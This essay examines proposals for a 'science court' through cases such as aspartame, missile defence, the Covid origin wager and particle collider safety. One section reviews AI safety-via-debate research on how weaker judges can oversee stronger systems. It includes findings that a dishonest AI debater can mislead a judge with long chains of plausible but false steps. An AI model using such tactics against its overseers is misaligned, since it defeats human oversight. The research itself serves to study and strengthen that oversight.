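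Mazur knew about this difficulty. The same chapter imagines a radiation study with a p-value of 0.06, which a strict reader would have to call negative even though, in Mazur's view, it clearly suggests that the radiation caused cancers. He treated this as a problem of wording. His favourite example of a factual question was whether chemicals that leaked from the dump at Love Canal, in New York State, had made people nearby ill. Anybody can ask that question without deciding what to do for the residents, but a yes or no answer still needs a standard of proof. Mazur showed that factual questions are easy to separate from policy questions, but he did not address the harder job of answering them.

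### Weedkiller and gloves

Jasanoff's claim goes further than Cranor's because it concerns the estimates used in the test as well as the level of proof. She had argued that honest experts can disagree about method.

Cranor lists some of the choices a cancer assessor has to make, such as how much weight to give a study that found harm against one that did not, and whether a tumour in a mouse that swallowed a chemical is evidence of risk to a worker who breathes it. Experts even disagree about which growths to count as tumours.

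A Canadian dispute shows how such choices can change the result. In 1985 the government cancelled the registration of alachlor, a weedkiller made by Monsanto, after it caused cancer in laboratory animals. Monsanto appealed to a review board, which heard evidence from both sides and in 1987 recommended letting alachlor back on the market, but the agriculture minister refused. Field lists the case among the procedures similar to a science court that people had tried, "if not with great success, at least without dire consequences".

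In their 1991 book *Value Assumptions in Risk Assessment*, Conrad Brunk, Lawrence Haworth and Brenda Lee traced the gap between the competing risk estimates in the dispute largely to value assumptions. For example, the dose a farmer receives depends on whether he wears gloves and protective clothing while spraying, and the government's scientists were less willing than Monsanto to assume that he would. The two sides could therefore reach very different estimates without either making an arithmetic error.

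This supports Jasanoff, but it also shows how a court could have handled the problem. How many farmers wear gloves is a factual question that observation can answer, but whether the law should protect a farmer who ignores the label is a question of values. Judges could have reported the dose with gloves and the dose without, along with what was known about farmers' habits, and left the minister to decide whether to protect farmers who don't wear them.

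Jasanoff objected to the "rigid cognitive separation" behind the science court, meaning the belief that an expert can keep policy entirely out of his thinking about facts. Kantrowitz had made only the weaker claim that people can separate facts from policy better if they try. He and Jasanoff disagreed more seriously about whether adversaries or negotiators would be better at finding hidden assumptions.

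### Estimates instead of verdicts

If the trouble comes from having to say yes or no, the judges could decline to do so. Merz and Frey (1994), reviewing Cranor's book *Regulating Toxic Substances*, proposed something close to this for government scientists. They thought scientists should state the range of uncertainty, their assumptions and the smallest effect they could have detected, without building caution into the estimates. Officials should then weigh that information against everything else.

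For the factory, a court could report that 15 workers had cancer where 10 would be normal, with a best estimate of a 50 per cent increase. The usual 95 per cent interval runs from a 16 per cent decrease to an increase of nearly 150 per cent. The judges could add that a test at the 5 per cent significance level on so few workers would miss a 50 per cent increase more than half the time. An official who read this could not mistake it for a finding that the chemical was safe. The European Environment Agency warns that people often misread studies without significant results in this way, and it wants researchers to concentrate on how large a hazard could be.

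The 95 per cent interval is also a convention. An 80 per cent interval would run from a 3 per cent increase to a 113 per cent increase, and so would exclude the possibility that the chemical has no effect. A reader can calculate either interval from the counts, but not from the word "negative" alone.

Government advisers have written findings like this. Mayo (1985) quotes a 1966 report by an FDA advisory committee on whether the contraceptive pill caused blood clots. The committee said that its data were "not adequate to confirm or refute" this, but suggested that if the pill did cause clots, it did so "very infrequently" relative to the number of users. Later studies supported the finding by showing that the pill does cause clots, but rarely. A number would still have been better than "very infrequently", since a rare effect among millions of women can mean many clots.

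Cranor doubted that neutral reports would help, because he thought an assessment with all the policy removed would be "nearly unintelligible to all but a small class of experts". That seems too pessimistic about the factory, where the whole report fits in a few sentences. It is more convincing for a chemical tested only on animals. Opposing experts might agree only on the tumour counts, because estimating the risk to a person on a low dose from mice on a high dose takes a chain of assumptions. If each of five assumptions could change the answer by a factor of three, the highest estimate would be 243 times the lowest. The judges could report that range honestly, but it would not help an official much. They could still say which assumption mattered most and what study would test it.

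Cranor preferred to drop the separation and have the public debate whole packages of data, standards of proof and policy. He thought it healthy for people to be sceptical of the scientists as well as the officials. But a debate over packages makes it easy for someone who dislikes the policy to attack the data, and officials would lose the list of agreed facts that Mazur found useful. Cranor also conceded that facts and values might be unusually hard to separate in cancer assessment, and that science courts might suit areas where the science was more settled.

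Sometimes an official needs a verdict anyway, and ordinary courts have a better arrangement for this than the task force did. Cranor points out that a murder defendant can be acquitted in one American jurisdiction and convicted in another on the same evidence of insanity, because the law sets different burdens of proof. Jurors do not choose the burden. A science court could work the same way if Congress or the agency told the judges in advance how sure they had to be and which side lost if they were not. This would also answer Merz and Frey, who could not see how anybody would choose Cranor's standards case by case. Officials might dislike announcing how much risk of a mistake they would accept, but if they left it out of their instructions, the judges would probably use the 5 per cent rule.

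## Does arguing before expert judges bring out the truth?

Even if an agency told its judges exactly how sure they had to be, the judges would still depend on what the two case managers chose to show them. Several critics thought this would ruin the court's findings, because an advocate's job is to win. Jurs reports that Abraham Sofaer, a law professor at Columbia, called adversary procedure "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth. He thought it put due process and neutral treatment ahead of a valid result. The political scientists Albert Matheny and Bruce Williams thought the supporters had confused a fair hearing with an accurate one. They feared that a ruling would acquire a "false validity" that discouraged anyone from looking further.

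A hearing can follow every rule and still mislead the judges. Suppose 30 of 40 studies of a chemical found no harm and ten found some. If each case manager has time to present eight, the judges hear eight studies on each side, and evidence that runs three to one looks evenly balanced. The task force's exchange of written statements would help, because one case manager could write that 30 of the 40 studies found no harm, and the other would have to accept it. But the exchange works only if the opponent knows about all 40.

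Wagner (2005) objected to adversary review more broadly, after American courts and two new laws had begun to let interested parties attack the quality of individual studies. She thought this was an unwise substitute for the scientific community's collective judgement. She was objecting to people with money at stake, so her criticism applies to Kantrowitz's plan only where a company or campaign group picks the case manager.

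Dorothy Nelkin and Richard Talbott doubted that anyone who knew enough to judge would also be neutral. Patent disputes suggest that expert judges are still worth having. Phillip Sperber, who wrote on patent negotiations, advised owners of doubtful patents to take their chances with an ordinary judge rather than an arbitrator who would know "exactly how weak the patent is". Sperber's advice would make little sense if experts ruled mainly from prejudice. Field likewise points out that people with weak cases have a reason to insist on decisions by non-experts.

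### Mock trials

In the early 1970s, the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker tested legal procedures on volunteers. In an experiment published with Allan Lind in 1972, participants judged a man who said he had acted in self-defence. Some had first read a series of similar cases in which the accused was clearly in the wrong, which led them to expect guilt. Participants then heard the same facts either from one person or from two advocates, one for each side. The expectation of guilt had less influence on those who heard two advocates.

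This is encouraging for Kantrowitz, because it suggests that opposing advocates can partly correct a judge who leans one way. But the alternative was one person reading aloud, a poor stand-in for an advisory committee whose members ask questions and request more data.

Another of their experiments supports the critics. Law students acting as lawyers could buy facts about a case from a stock prepared by the researchers. Students who worked for one client kept buying when the first facts were unfavourable, while neutral investigators in the same position stopped sooner. The evidence that reached the judge therefore made the weaker side look stronger than the whole stock of facts would have. In a science court, this effect would help the maker of a dangerous product as much as a lone critic whom everybody had ignored.

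Experts also tend to favour whoever hires them. In a 2013 experiment, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the files of the same offenders, telling some they worked for the prosecution and others they worked for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. The gap was wider on a scale that called for clinical judgement than on one made up of simple items such as past convictions. These experts had no previous commitment to either side, whereas the task force wanted case managers who had already taken sides. It relied on the judges to allow for the bias.

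In 1978 Thibaut and Walker turned their work into a general theory that divides disputes into two kinds. Some are about justice, such as how two heirs should divide an estate. In these, they thought the parties should control the presentation of the case, because only they know what matters to them, and a third party should decide. Other disputes are about truth, and for these they thought a neutral third party should control both the investigation and the decision. For mixed disputes, they suggested that a neutral third party settle the facts first, followed by an adversary hearing about what was fair.

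Jurs cites them in support of Kantrowitz because they wrote that in scientific matters "the decisionmaker should be a scientist (or panel of scientists)". Like him, they wanted to deal with the facts before the policy. But they would have taken control of the case away from the advocates, so their theory supports his choice of judges but not his procedure.

Thibaut and Walker's theory assumes that people will trust the neutral investigator, but in the disputes Kantrowitz had in mind they usually did not. Thibaut and Walker had also found that participants in mock disputes thought adversary hearings fairer than other kinds, even when they lost. A science court could only advise, so it would need the losers to take its findings seriously. It might therefore have to give up some accuracy to be believed, although nobody has measured how much.

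### The aspartame board

The FDA came closer to a real test of the idea than any laboratory experiment could. In 1973 the drug company G. D. Searle asked it to approve aspartame, a low-calorie sweetener. The agency did so in 1974 but suspended the approval the next year, after objections and doubts about Searle's research. John Olney, a brain researcher at Washington University in St Louis, feared that aspartame could damage children's brains and might cause brain tumours.

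The agency convened a Public Board of Inquiry, which heard the case early in 1980. The judges were the neuroanatomist Walle Nauta, the pathologist Peter Lampert and the nutrition scientist Vernon Young. Scientists with differing views gave evidence, and Jasanoff notes that scientists also did all the questioning. Some commentators called it a kind of science court, while others thought it was more like a seminar because nobody argued for a particular policy.

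The board found that aspartame was not a danger to children's brains at the expected doses, but that the rat studies could not rule out brain tumours. It advised the FDA to withhold approval until more tests were done. In July 1981 a new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, overrode the advice and approved aspartame for tabletop use. He and the board interpreted the same rat studies differently, partly because they disagreed about how often such rats develop brain tumours without the sweetener.

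Jasanoff credits the board with bringing out the disagreements, but it had many critics. Some suspected the judges of disciplinary and institutional bias (two of the three came from MIT). Lawyers complained that the findings had no clear legal status and that the board had not cited the record to support them. Jasanoff suspects the approval went fairly smoothly only because the agency felt free to ignore its judges.

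It is hard to say whether the board was right. In 2006 Unhee Lim and colleagues reported on nearly half a million older Americans and found no link between drinks containing aspartame and brain cancer, so Hayes seems to have been right about the sweetener. But the judges had said only that the studies available in 1980 could not rule out that it caused tumours, and the later study does not make that statement false.

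American law puts the burden of proof on the maker of a food additive, and the decision whether to keep aspartame off the market in the meantime depended on that burden. The board applied the rule strictly, while Hayes decided that Searle had met the burden. A judge who followed Kantrowitz's rules would have stopped after describing the evidence. The public could then have seen that Hayes and the board disagreed about the tumour rate in untreated rats, which other laboratories could check.

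### Love Canal and missile defence

Mazur describes the hearings that Kantrowitz ran at Berkeley and Dartmouth in the 1980s as much less formal. They covered the health effects of the chemicals at Love Canal and President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield plan that the press called Star Wars. The participants behaved as they would in a college seminar, except that nobody could bring up policy. Students, professors and members of the public attended, and most of them apparently found the hearings instructive.

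*Star Wars* (Mandel, 1986), an article in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, describes the missile hearing held at the college on 24 May 1985. Edward Gerry, who had served on a team that advised Reagan on defence technology, spoke for the programme. Richard Garwin, the physicist whose report on the supersonic transport the Nixon White House had kept secret, spoke against it. They spent the morning sorting statements into agreed and disputed ones, and agreed on fifteen. That left almost nothing to argue about in the public debate planned for the afternoon. Kantrowitz said he was "absolutely flabbergasted" and that the agreement had been embarrassing.

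Some of the fifteen statements were not worth much, and Mandel thought they were hardly breakthroughs. One said that the programme was exploring possible solutions to every countermeasure raised in public, which did not show that any of those solutions would work. But Gerry also accepted that countermeasures were a fundamental problem for any high-performance defence, and that no workable system could let an enemy place mines in space within lethal range of its satellites.

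These admissions mattered because other supporters were telling the public something different. Robert Jastrow, a Dartmouth scientist who had written a book in favour of the shield, argued that Soviet leaders did not believe they could defeat a defence by changing their missiles. A voter who had read only Jastrow would have learned something useful from Gerry's statement. The hearing would have been less informative to someone who had heard only that the shield was a fantasy, because it did not establish that the shield was impossible. Kantrowitz concluded that it was arrogant to predict either success or failure at that stage.

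The agreement did not end the wider argument either. Jay Lawrence, a Dartmouth physicist who opposed the programme, called the technical and political questions "coupled" because people need a realistic idea of what the shield could do before they can ask whether it would make war less likely. Gregory Fossedal, a journalist who promoted the programme, denied that the debate was scientific at all. He thought people mostly agreed about which defences were plausible and disagreed about whether an imperfect one was worth having. If he was right, the fifteen statements resolved a side issue but not the main disagreement.

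The hearing was also less independent than a formal court would have been. Gerry, one of the advocates, had helped to develop a new kind of high-power laser at the laboratory run by Kantrowitz, the organiser. The exchange may have gone well partly because nobody in the room had the power to end the programme.

Still, other opponents have also found that they disagreed less than they expected. In Weisberg's *Scientists in SDI Debate Look for Middle Ground*, a University of New Mexico physicist describes a mediated public discussion of missile defence with a vice-president of the Sandia weapons laboratory, and says he had "suspected we were further apart". Mazur found the same at Syracuse and in the hearings Kantrowitz ran.

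This is the best-supported finding from the small trials, though it has little to do with judges. Neither Gerry nor Garwin needed a ruling to agree, and Mazur came to think that such hearings could work without judges. Kantrowitz was more confident, claiming in 1995 that experience had confirmed that scientists produce less "self-serving noise" when they have to answer expert opponents. The hearings are consistent with this, but he ran them, and nobody compared them with the same experts speaking unopposed.

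In 1994 Mazur proposed a different sort of subject for a science court, facilitated communication, in which a helper supports the hand of an autistic person who types. People disagreed about whose thoughts the typing expressed. Field writes that nobody objected at the conference where Mazur suggested this. By then, researchers had found a more decisive method than a hearing. They showed the helper and the autistic person different pictures, and the typed word named the picture the helper had seen. A hearing could be useful in a case like this if it got the opponents to agree beforehand on what such a test would prove.

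### The Covid-19 wager

A bet led to the fullest recent attempt to settle a scientific dispute before judges. Rootclaim, a company founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, estimates the probabilities of rival explanations for controversial events. It had concluded that the Covid-19 virus probably escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and offered to bet $100,000 on a debate. Peter Miller, an American who had studied the question in his spare time, accepted. He argued that the virus had passed from animals to people at the city's Huanan seafood market.

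The two sides agreed on the judges and paid them. Will Van Treuren had a doctorate in microbiology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer was an applied mathematician. Both could follow the evidence, but neither had built a career on the origin of the virus, which is roughly what the task force had meant by an adjacent field. Wilf and Miller debated in three long video sessions and exchanged written material.

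Wilf stressed that the outbreak had begun in a city whose laboratories studied related viruses. He also stressed that the virus had a furin cleavage site, a feature that helps it infect human cells and that its close relatives lack. Miller stressed that the earliest known cases clustered around the market. In February 2024 both judges ruled for Miller, and he collected the money.

Wilf paid up without changing his mind. He complained that a live debate rewards the speaker who can recall more details under pressure, and that the judges had made mistakes in combining the probabilities. The complaint about recall is reasonable and resembles what Sofaer said about trials, though Wilf himself had proposed the debate. Eugene Garfield, who edited *The Scientist*, had predicted this reaction. In an essay reprinted in *Can a Science Court Settle Controversies Between Scientists?* (1989), he wrote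 that he could not imagine the losing side of a science court "packing up its tent, and going home".

The complaint about probabilities points to a more serious problem, which is that judges can agree about every fact and still disagree enormously about how the facts combine. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a long account of the debate, collected estimates from six people who had taken part or followed it closely, and they differed by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Some of this came from multiplying many pieces of evidence as if they were independent. If ten facts each favour one explanation by three to one, multiplying them gives odds of 59,049 to one. But if all ten reflect the same underlying fact, such as where doctors looked for early cases, the odds are still about three to one.

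Nobody yet knows whether the verdict was right. A survey of 168 experts by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, published the same month, put the average probability of a natural origin at 77 per cent, so the judges reached the same conclusion as most specialists. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. The debate did show that an amateur with good arguments can win before judges who know the field. Critics at Leesburg had worried that less prominent scientists would never win against a science court's ruling.

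### Testing debate with AI models

Disputes such as those over aspartame and Covid-19 are hard to learn from because the answer was unknown or became known only long afterwards. Researchers in artificial intelligence have instead tested debate on questions whose answers they already know. Two advocates argue for different answers, and the researchers count how often the judge picks the right one.

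Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted people to be able to supervise AI systems with greater knowledge than their own. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), they proposed that two systems argue in front of a human judge. They hypothesized that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

A long sum illustrates the reasoning. Suppose one system adds up a million numbers and gives a false total, and the judge has no time to check it. The opponent asks for the totals of the first half and the second half. If they add up to the false total, at least one of them must be false, so the opponent picks that half and asks for the totals of its two halves. After about twenty rounds only one number is left, and the judge can expose the error by looking up that number instead of checking the whole sum.

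A small test used a program that recognised handwritten digits from only a few pixels. With six pixels it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When two systems took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit, it was right 88.9 per cent of the time.

Later experiments used written arguments, usually about a multiple-choice question that is hard to answer without reading a long story. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could see only short quotations from it. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues at New York University found that giving people one or two rounds of opposing arguments did not help them. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues at the same university let human debaters and judges continue for as long as the judge liked. They compared debate with a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong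 one otherwise.

Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in 2024. They used both people and weaker language models as judges, and compared judges who saw a debate with judges who answered without help.

| Experiment | Judge | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | digit program, six pixels | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | people | 74% (one adviser) | 84% |
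| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | people | 60% (no help) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | weaker language model | 48% (no help) | 76% |

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people's mistakes fell from 40 in every hundred questions to 12. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. Sofaer's objection implies the opposite, since a better advocate should be better at defending a falsehood. Persuasiveness probably helped the debater with the true answer more, because the story contained better evidence for that answer.

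Michael and colleagues also traced 46 per cent of judges' errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, such as missing the passage that would have settled the matter. A science court with a poor case manager would run the same risk, which is a good reason to worry about choosing case managers by a method borrowed from building contracts.

The gains shrink when the judge can already see all the evidence. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger comparison in 2024, with weaker models judging stronger ones on reading, mathematics, coding and other tasks. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had read something the judge had not, but otherwise the results were mixed.

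Salman Rahman and colleagues came closest to Kantrowitz's concerns in 2025 by using disputed claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Some of their human judges held mainstream views and others were sceptical of them. Debate between two AI systems made the judges 10 per cent more accurate overall than a single AI adviser did. The gain was 15.2 per cent for judges with mainstream views but only 4.7 per cent for the sceptics, who had started out further from the right answer. An opposing advocate therefore moved prejudiced judges in the right direction, as in Thibaut and Walker's self-defence experiment, but much of the prejudice remained. This partly justifies Nelkin's worry about predisposed judges, even when the advocates are good.

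Other results from 2025 show that debate often fails when the supervisor is much weaker than the system it supervises. Joshua Engels and colleagues tested a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, where the weaker player would expect to score about 9 per cent. The supervisor succeeded in 51.7 per cent of debates, far more often than in the other games they tried, but still failed in nearly half.

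Andrea Wynn and colleagues studied a more cooperative arrangement, in which several models discussed a question and could revise their answers. Sometimes the group became less accurate because models switched from correct answers to match the others. The experiment involved no people or public policy, but, like Jacoby's complaint about the medical consensus panels, it suggests that negotiation may not avoid the faults of debate.

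In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the failure that is hardest to repair. In trials with human debaters on physics problems, a dishonest debater could build a long argument from many plausible steps. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false but could not say which step was wrong. The method of halving the sum fails here because it only works if somebody knows which half contains the error. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a repair in which one debater presents the steps and the other has to assign a probability to each. They proved that an honest debater can win without doing vastly more work than a dishonest one, as long as the conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in those probabilities.

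### What carries over to human experts

Some of this applies almost directly to a science court. A government usually hears one adviser or one committee, and the experiments suggest that an opponent who has read the same material would catch errors that the adviser leaves in. The task force's judges, who came from neighbouring fields, would know less than the case managers, and debate has helped most when the judge knows less than the debaters. The experiments also suggest that debate works better with long exchanges than with short ones, and with evidence that the judge can check. In the reading tests, a program compared quotations with the story, so the judges could trust that they were real.

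In a dispute over a commercial product, the advocates often do not have the same information. Searle had commissioned many of the studies that the aspartame board examined, and critics can only cross-examine a company about data they know exist. A science court would have needed a rule that both case managers see all the material before they exchange statements. Otherwise, the side with less information would fail to ask its best questions, and the judges would not know.

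In most of the experiments, the researchers told each AI debater which answer to defend, so a model with the wrong answer kept defending it to the end. Human opponents can concede points. Gerry and Garwin did, and their concessions were the most valuable part of the day. An experiment that counted how often a debater honestly conceded a point would be a better model of Kantrowitz's hearings.

Scientists may also fear losing standing or a grant if they admit a mistake in public. This fear can make them stubborn, but it encourages the caution that Kantrowitz was counting on. The experiments with AI models cannot show how strong the fear is, since losing a debate has no such consequences for a model.

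The biggest difference is that the story contained the right answer, while Mazur's trials were missing data that more argument could not have supplied. A debate can still show which missing measurement matters, as the aspartame hearing did with the tumour rate in untreated rats.

Many technical disputes also resemble the physics problems that defeated the honest debaters. The case for or against a risk may rest on a long chain of calculations and assumptions, and an expert may distrust the conclusion without being able to identify the error. An adversary hearing is unfair to that expert because its rules favor specific objections. Scientist-judges who understood this could ask each side how often chains of this length have later proved to contain errors that nobody noticed at the time.

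## Could a science court judge a collider's chance of destroying the Earth?

The safety case for particle colliders was a chain of this kind. A collider smashes atomic nuclei or smaller particles together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), newspapers reported a fear that it might destroy the Earth. The fear returned before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, switched on the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008.

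Neither laboratory held anything like a science court. The question looks well suited to one because it is factual, officials had a decision to make, and almost everyone agrees that destroying the Earth would be bad.

### Black holes, strangelets and a new vacuum

One fear was that a collision might squeeze matter into a microscopic black hole, which would sink into the Earth and slowly swallow it. Most physicists expect such a small black hole to vanish almost at once by emitting Hawking radiation, which causes black holes to lose energy and shrink.

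Another was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it is not, a violent enough collision might tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Most of the argument at Brookhaven was about strangelets, which are hypothetical small clumps of strange matter. Ordinary matter contains up and down quarks, and strange matter would also contain strange quarks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one that came to rest in ordinary matter would attract the nearest nucleus, absorb it, grow and attract another. This might eventually turn the Earth into a very dense ball about 100 metres in radius.

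Nobody has observed strange matter. Theorists thought it unlikely to have a negative charge, and even less likely that a collision, which flings hundreds of quarks apart, would leave a large clump of it intact. In 1999 the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson reviewed these improbable steps in *Nature* and wrote that the word "unlikely", however often repeated, "just isn't enough" to calm fears of a total disaster.

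### The laboratories choose their own reviewers

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), an American lawyer's study of the collider disputes, describes how the strangelet scare began. In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to ease a public worry about black holes, but he also brought up strangelets. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", and reporters then wanted to know about strangelets. *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (Physics World, 1999) reports that after the *Sunday Times* of London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth", Brookhaven replied that there was "no chance" of a disaster.

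Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists to look into it: Wilczek, Wit Busza and Robert Jaffe of MIT, and Jack Sandweiss of Yale. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) concluded that "well-established physical laws" firmly excluded all three disasters and that there was no reason to delay.

Under the task force's 1976 rules, Wilczek could have argued that the collider was safe but not judged the case, because he had already given his opinion in public. The other three would also have been doubtful judges. Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, reports the complaint that the laboratory had picked all four and that all of them arguably had career stakes in the collider's success. The laboratory also had a reason to hurry. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, points out that a delay could have helped CERN,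 which was planning similar experiments.

CERN's reviews were similar. A study group concluded in 2003 that the LHC presented no danger. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) confirmed this. Four of the five members of the group that wrote it worked at CERN, and one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had just co-written the main study of the black-hole danger. Johnson notes that CERN never presented the 2008 group as independent, and that it did not cite the papers of one critic.

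None of this shows that the physicists were wrong. But neither laboratory appointed anybody to argue the other side.

### The evidence from the Moon and the stars

The main safety argument relies on cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. For billions of years, some of them have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could start a catastrophe, the Moon and many stars should have disappeared by now. The argument is attractive because it does not require a complete theory of strange matter.

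The argument does require natural collisions to be enough like artificial ones, and the physicists found an important difference. Brookhaven's reviewers had started from the survival of the Moon. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, a group associated with CERN, noticed that because a cosmic ray hits the Moon from one side, any strangelet it made would fly off at high speed and probably break up before it stopped. In a collider two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet would be left almost at rest, with time to start absorbing nuclei. The Moon's survival was therefore much weaker evidence than it had seemed.

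The group based its estimate on stars instead. Cosmic rays also collide with each other in space, and stars would eventually sweep up any strangelets these collisions produced. Those stars would then explode, but astronomers see only about five such explosions per millennium. The group calculated from this rate that the chance of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 million for each year that RHIC ran.

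This argument was also flawed, because a strangelet might last long enough to do damage in a laboratory but decay before it reached a star. Busza and colleagues accepted the point in a revised version of their report in May 2000. They no longer treated the cosmic rays as central to the case and relied instead on theoretical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets could not be produced.

In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another problem: the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody lives on the planets that were destroyed. Even if such disasters were common, every observer would be on a planet that had escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion did not change.

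Dar's group, like Tegmark and Bostrom, concluded that the risk was tiny, but they found errors in the case for safety, and determined opponents might have found more.

### Calogero's red team and Kent's 120 deaths

Francesco Calogero, a physicist in Rome, wanted to appoint such opponents. He had been secretary general of the Pugwash Conferences, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. In *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, Calogero (2000) wrote that he was not seriously worried about either collider. He was more disturbed that his colleagues seemed to care more about what the public would think than about complete objectivity.

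He proposed two groups of experts. A blue team would make an objective assessment, and a red team would try its hardest to prove that the experiment was dangerous. The blue team could reply that the red team's case relied on too many far-fetched assumptions, and the officials responsible could follow the debate. He understood that builders and regulators of nuclear power stations already did something similar. His plan is close to Kantrowitz's, with the teams acting as case managers, but it has no judges.

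Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, took the role without being appointed. He offered his paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000), as a contribution from the contrarian team. He pointed out that in everyday research a scientist can sensibly ignore an idea with a 1 per cent chance of being right, but a 1 per cent chance of error is alarming when the error might end the world.

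Kent (2003) later criticised the numbers in the risk assessments. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* multiplied each upper limit on the risk by the six billion people then alive. The limit of Dar's group, 1 in 50 million over the collider's planned ten years, gave 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit in the revised Brookhaven report, 1 in 100,000, gave 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people.

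De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the upper limit on the risk by the world's population. He was partly right, as Kent conceded, because the figures were upper limits rather than estimates, and the true risk may well be zero. But Kent was answering people who had said that the limits were reassuring in themselves. The first Brookhaven report had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and its writers removed the phrase after Kent complained.

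A science court would have easily corrected this particular mistake. "Comfortable" is a value judgement, so the judges would have struck it out before the hearing, as they would have struck out "negligible" in the invented radiation case. Officials would then have seen only the figure of 1 in 10,000 and had to decide for themselves whether it was comfortable.

The court would also have had to publish its final findings. Kent understood that the government had authorised RHIC partly because of the original report, and he did not know of any attempt by Brookhaven to have it reauthorised. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

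### Did Posner want a science court?

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who helped found the economic analysis of law, discussed the colliders in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He had little faith in the existing arrangements, and wrote in the chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks* that protective measures "cannot be left to scientists".

By Stone's account, Posner put RHIC's benefits at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion, for a net benefit of $400 million. He then assumed, for the sake of argument, a 1 in 10 million chance each year that the collider would destroy the human race, a loss he valued at $600 trillion. That added about $500 million to the costs over ten years, so the collider was no longer worth running.

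In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) called the benefits and the probability "profoundly squishy" and showed how easily changing either one reverses the answer. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 500 million, the risk costs only about $10 million and the collider is worth running again. If the research is worth $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider is a waste of money even if it is perfectly safe.

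Posner discussed a science court by name, but his reviewers disagree about how strongly he favored it. Slate's *Risky Business* lists among his proposals a "science court" of experts to review dangerous government research, along with a federal board that could forbid research posing an "undue risk" to human survival. Issues in Science and Technology's *Thinking about the indeterminate* describes him only as evaluating the idea. Peter (2005), reviewing the book on the Bayesian Investor Blog, found Posner's comments "ambivalent" and quoted his doubt that the specialist patent court does better than ordinary courts. Jurs counts that court as a success.

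The milder accounts are probably more accurate, since Stone says that Posner offered his remedies for discussion, not immediate action. Posner was firmer that "neutral experts" should carefully analyze the costs and benefits before Brookhaven upgraded the collider.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a perfectly honest review puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why nobody should simply adopt that number. The reviewers calculated the chance of disaster assuming their argument is sound, so they cannot have included the chance that they made a mistake they don't know about.

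Call the disaster X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) means the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) the chance if it is not. In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000:

P(X) = (1 in a billion × 0.999) + (1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000) ≈ 1 in a million

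The result is a thousand times the reviewers' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Making the original figure smaller would hardly lower the result. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, records that Mangano, at an Oxford conference, put the chance of black holes at the LHC causing a disaster below 1 in 10⁴⁰ (a one followed by forty zeros). Combining that figure with the same two guesses about mistakes also gives 1 in a million.

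The numbers are only illustrative, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not unreasonably high. One statistical study suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The argument about stars from Dar's group takes about thirty steps, and if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 3 in 1,000 chance of containing one.

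Physicists have made large mistakes in dangerous experiments. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction in one of the ingredients. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

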